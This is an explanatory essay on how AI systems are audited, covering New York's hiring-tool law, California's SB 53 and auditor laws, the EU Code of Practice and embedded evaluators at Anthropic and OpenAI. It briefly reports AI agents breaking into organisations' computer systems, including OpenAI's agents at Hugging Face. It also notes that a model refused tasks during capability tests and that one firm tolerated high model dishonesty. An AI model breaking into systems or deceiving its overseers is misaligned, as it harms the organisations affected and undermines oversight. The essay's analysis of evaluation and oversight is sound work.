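### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. These figures are surprisingly low, given that surveys suggest hiring software is widespread. But the researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law.

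The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one has to publish an audit. Each employer judges whether its own tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. An employer that has posted no audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have an audit it keeps private. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". It is a form of the denominator problem, because researchers can count the published audits but not the employers that should have published one.

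Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really treat groups that equally, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. In a hypothetical example, 100 employers get good results and 100 get bad ones. If 17 employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, 94% of the published audits will look good even though half the tools did badly.

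An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to keep it private. The penalty for doing so is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.5 would help the plaintiffs.

The city had little chance of catching such employers. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, but applicants often don't know that software has scored them. The department also keeps no central collection of audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months and describes extensive difficulties in finding them.

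In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company. The department had received only two complaints. It struggled most to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's own summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

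The impact ratio has formally reached the fourth level of uptake, binding with a penalty, because the city can fine an employer that fails to publish it. In practice most employers could ignore it, for reasons that had little to do with the formula. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers decided these questions themselves.

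### California's "trust but verify"

California took the opposite approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which lets developers choose their own metrics. A compute threshold determines which models the law covers, so developers have less room than New York's employers to argue that they are exempt. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set values for these risk thresholds or require them to be numerical, so one developer can use a test score while another uses a qualitative term such as "significant".

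An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors. A July 2025 version of SB 53 still provided for third-party assessments, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but SB 53 passed without requiring annual independent audits, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without strong outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

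The law follows the principle of "trust but verify", which Bommasani and colleagues recommended in their report for the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the principle is meant to work. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims.

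The approach is a response to what the Carnegie report calls an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence lawmakers can use to write better rules later. A legislature that prescribed a metric in 2025 would have chosen it before most of this evidence existed.

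The report, published in November 2026, calls SB 53 a critical but insufficient first step. The "verify" half of the principle is less developed than the "trust" half because California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. Officials also have to decide how detailed the published frameworks must be.

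The report isn't a fully independent assessment. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report that proposed the approach. The assessment discloses that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Its influence may extend beyond California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

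### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets out how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks, which the EU AI Act does not explain in detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers, levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. They must also set and justify acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they will treat a risk as acceptable. Their evaluations should be scientifically rigorous, including by being valid and reproducible. These demands go further than SB 53's, but developers still choose the metrics and limits.

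Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers also have too much freedom to decide how much justification is enough. For example, OpenAI trains its Astra model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model sometimes refused tasks during capability tests. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks.

How testers count refusals can change a score considerably. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its success rate is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. Counting them as successes is the cautious choice, because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible, but objects that OpenAI presented it like any other technical detail and that no rule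 required the company to identify it as a judgement about which error to prefer.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can therefore check a developer's test results by repeating the tests, which New York City could not do with a hiring tool. Even if the repeated tests confirm the results, the Commission still has to decide whether the developer's own acceptance criteria were good enough. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would give the Commission more information but not set a common limit on risk.

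### Converting a legal duty into a metric

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a specification, TS 104 008, for turning general duties into measurements that software can check. The method is called continuous auditing based conformity assessment. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, a company lists the requirements that apply to its AI system, from laws, standards or contracts, and links them to qualities such as accuracy, privacy and avoidance of bias. For each quality, it identifies what could go wrong, then chooses a metric and a threshold.

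With a hiring tool, for example, the duty is not to discriminate, and one risk is that the tool will select too few women. The company could choose the impact ratio as the metric and 0.8 as the threshold. Software would recalculate the ratio every month and whenever the company updated the model. If the ratio fell to 0.75, the software would record a failure, and a named person would be responsible for dealing with it. An annual audit might not detect the same problem for almost a year.

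The company can assess itself or give outside auditors access to the evidence. A certification body could also use this evidence to keep a certificate up to date. An updated certificate would suit AI systems better than a report on a version the company replaced months ago.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Suppose the company checks the ratio every week, and a fair tool has a 5% chance of failing each check through luck. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

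1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The company could combine several weeks of data or lower the threshold, but both would make it slower to detect a real problem.

The method is less suited to duties that have no obvious metric. A company that must keep catastrophic risk acceptable might choose its chatbot's refusal rate as its metric. Software could track that rate every hour, but the rate has no established relation to catastrophe. Because the company lists the requirements and derives the thresholds, an outside auditor needs to examine those choices as well as the results.

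### California and the White House turn to auditors

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' computer systems, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about evaluators, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

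These laws regulate auditors but leave open whether AI developers must hire them. On 18 November, a panel of four experts convened by Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The panel also wanted the state to set baseline safety standards, which would reverse SB 53's central choice to leave those standards to the companies.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. Developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of these proposals is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier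 Becerra, has promised to follow through on the plan, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It did not explain how auditors should conduct their reviews.

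The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

- *By 31 December 2026*, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- *By 31 January 2027*, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

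As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says the controls should ensure that models do not access computer systems "in unexpected ways", but it gives no metric for this.

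### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave the broadest access to METR, the nonprofit that developed the time horizon metric. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November.

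The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
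| Main restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and limits on which employees it can talk to freely |
| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Response to redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

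Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations. For example, if an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo researcher that her team had skipped a safety test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined.

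OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

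OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the agreements fall well short of that. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

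Anthropic's other evaluators also get less access than METR. The company has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

An evaluator with limited access can conclude less from a metric. With only one model and its test results, an evaluator can check whether the developer calculated a 2% failure rate correctly, but would need wider access to discover that the developer ran five versions of the test and reported the most favourable one.

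An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, into the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face shows how much evaluators depend on a developer's cooperation. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that when deciding what to write and redact, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in future.

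In a report carried by The Indian Express, Reuters also found that both companies had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Ten days later, it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

### Who should pay and choose the auditors

Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, although it says it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also has other business with the company it will evaluate. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding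 tool, Claude Code.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares paid AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could hire whichever agency offered the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recommends that companies and governments pool the money for evaluators instead.

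Pooled funding would not remove every source of pressure on auditors. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to get access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying.

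SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges wrote this a month before METR's terms became public. The ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism because it lets METR publish unwelcome findings, though Anthropic could still end the arrangement afterwards.

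Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

California's panel suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies, which could not reward them with another contract. But the officials would need enough expertise to choose good auditors and recognise poor work. Without that expertise, a regulator can perform badly, as New York City's did when it reviewed 32 employers and missed most of the problems that the comptroller found.

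### Auditing without agreed standards

AI evaluators have no common set of rules like the ones financial auditors use to check companies' accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, including for what evaluators should be able to see and how they should report it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that this lack of standards gives AI companies leverage over what evaluators report.

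In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter listing minimum conditions for evaluators, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These conditions could make an audit more independent, but they wouldn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

Before anyone settles that question, evaluators can still check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the published scores match the raw results, and whether it changed a threshold after seeing a score. These checks need only the developer's records and commitments. An auditor could have made all of them at xAI in 2025, for example, without endorsing its decision to tolerate a dishonesty rate of almost 50%.

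Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that evaluators may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies using voluntary tests to reassure the public without seriously looking for problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. New York's experience doesn't settle the disagreement, because its law was too weak to show what a strict one would do.

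### Would a fixed metric freeze a poor measure?

Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic because AI changes quickly. The virology test supports her argument, because a limit set near the experts' average was soon out of date. If a law had contained that limit, developers would have had to keep applying it until legislators amended the law.

Local Law 144 supports this argument less than it may seem to. Its formula is narrow, but letting employers decide whether the law applied to them weakened it more. California's SB 53 avoids much of that problem by using a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers, but it lets them set their own risk thresholds. The public can therefore see that two companies have frameworks but cannot tell which company accepts more risk.

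A regulator could require comparable information without setting a pass mark. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points in a model's development where companies must make value judgements. Each developer would state what it decided at each point and why. The Commission could see, for instance, that four developers count refusals as successes and a fifth counts them as failures, and then ask the fifth to justify its choice.

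California's panel prefers state standards that refer to national and international ones. If standards bodies updated the national and international standards as testing improved, the state would not have to write every new test itself. But it would depend on those bodies to keep up with the technology, and AI companies' employees already help write some of the benchmarks those bodies might adopt.
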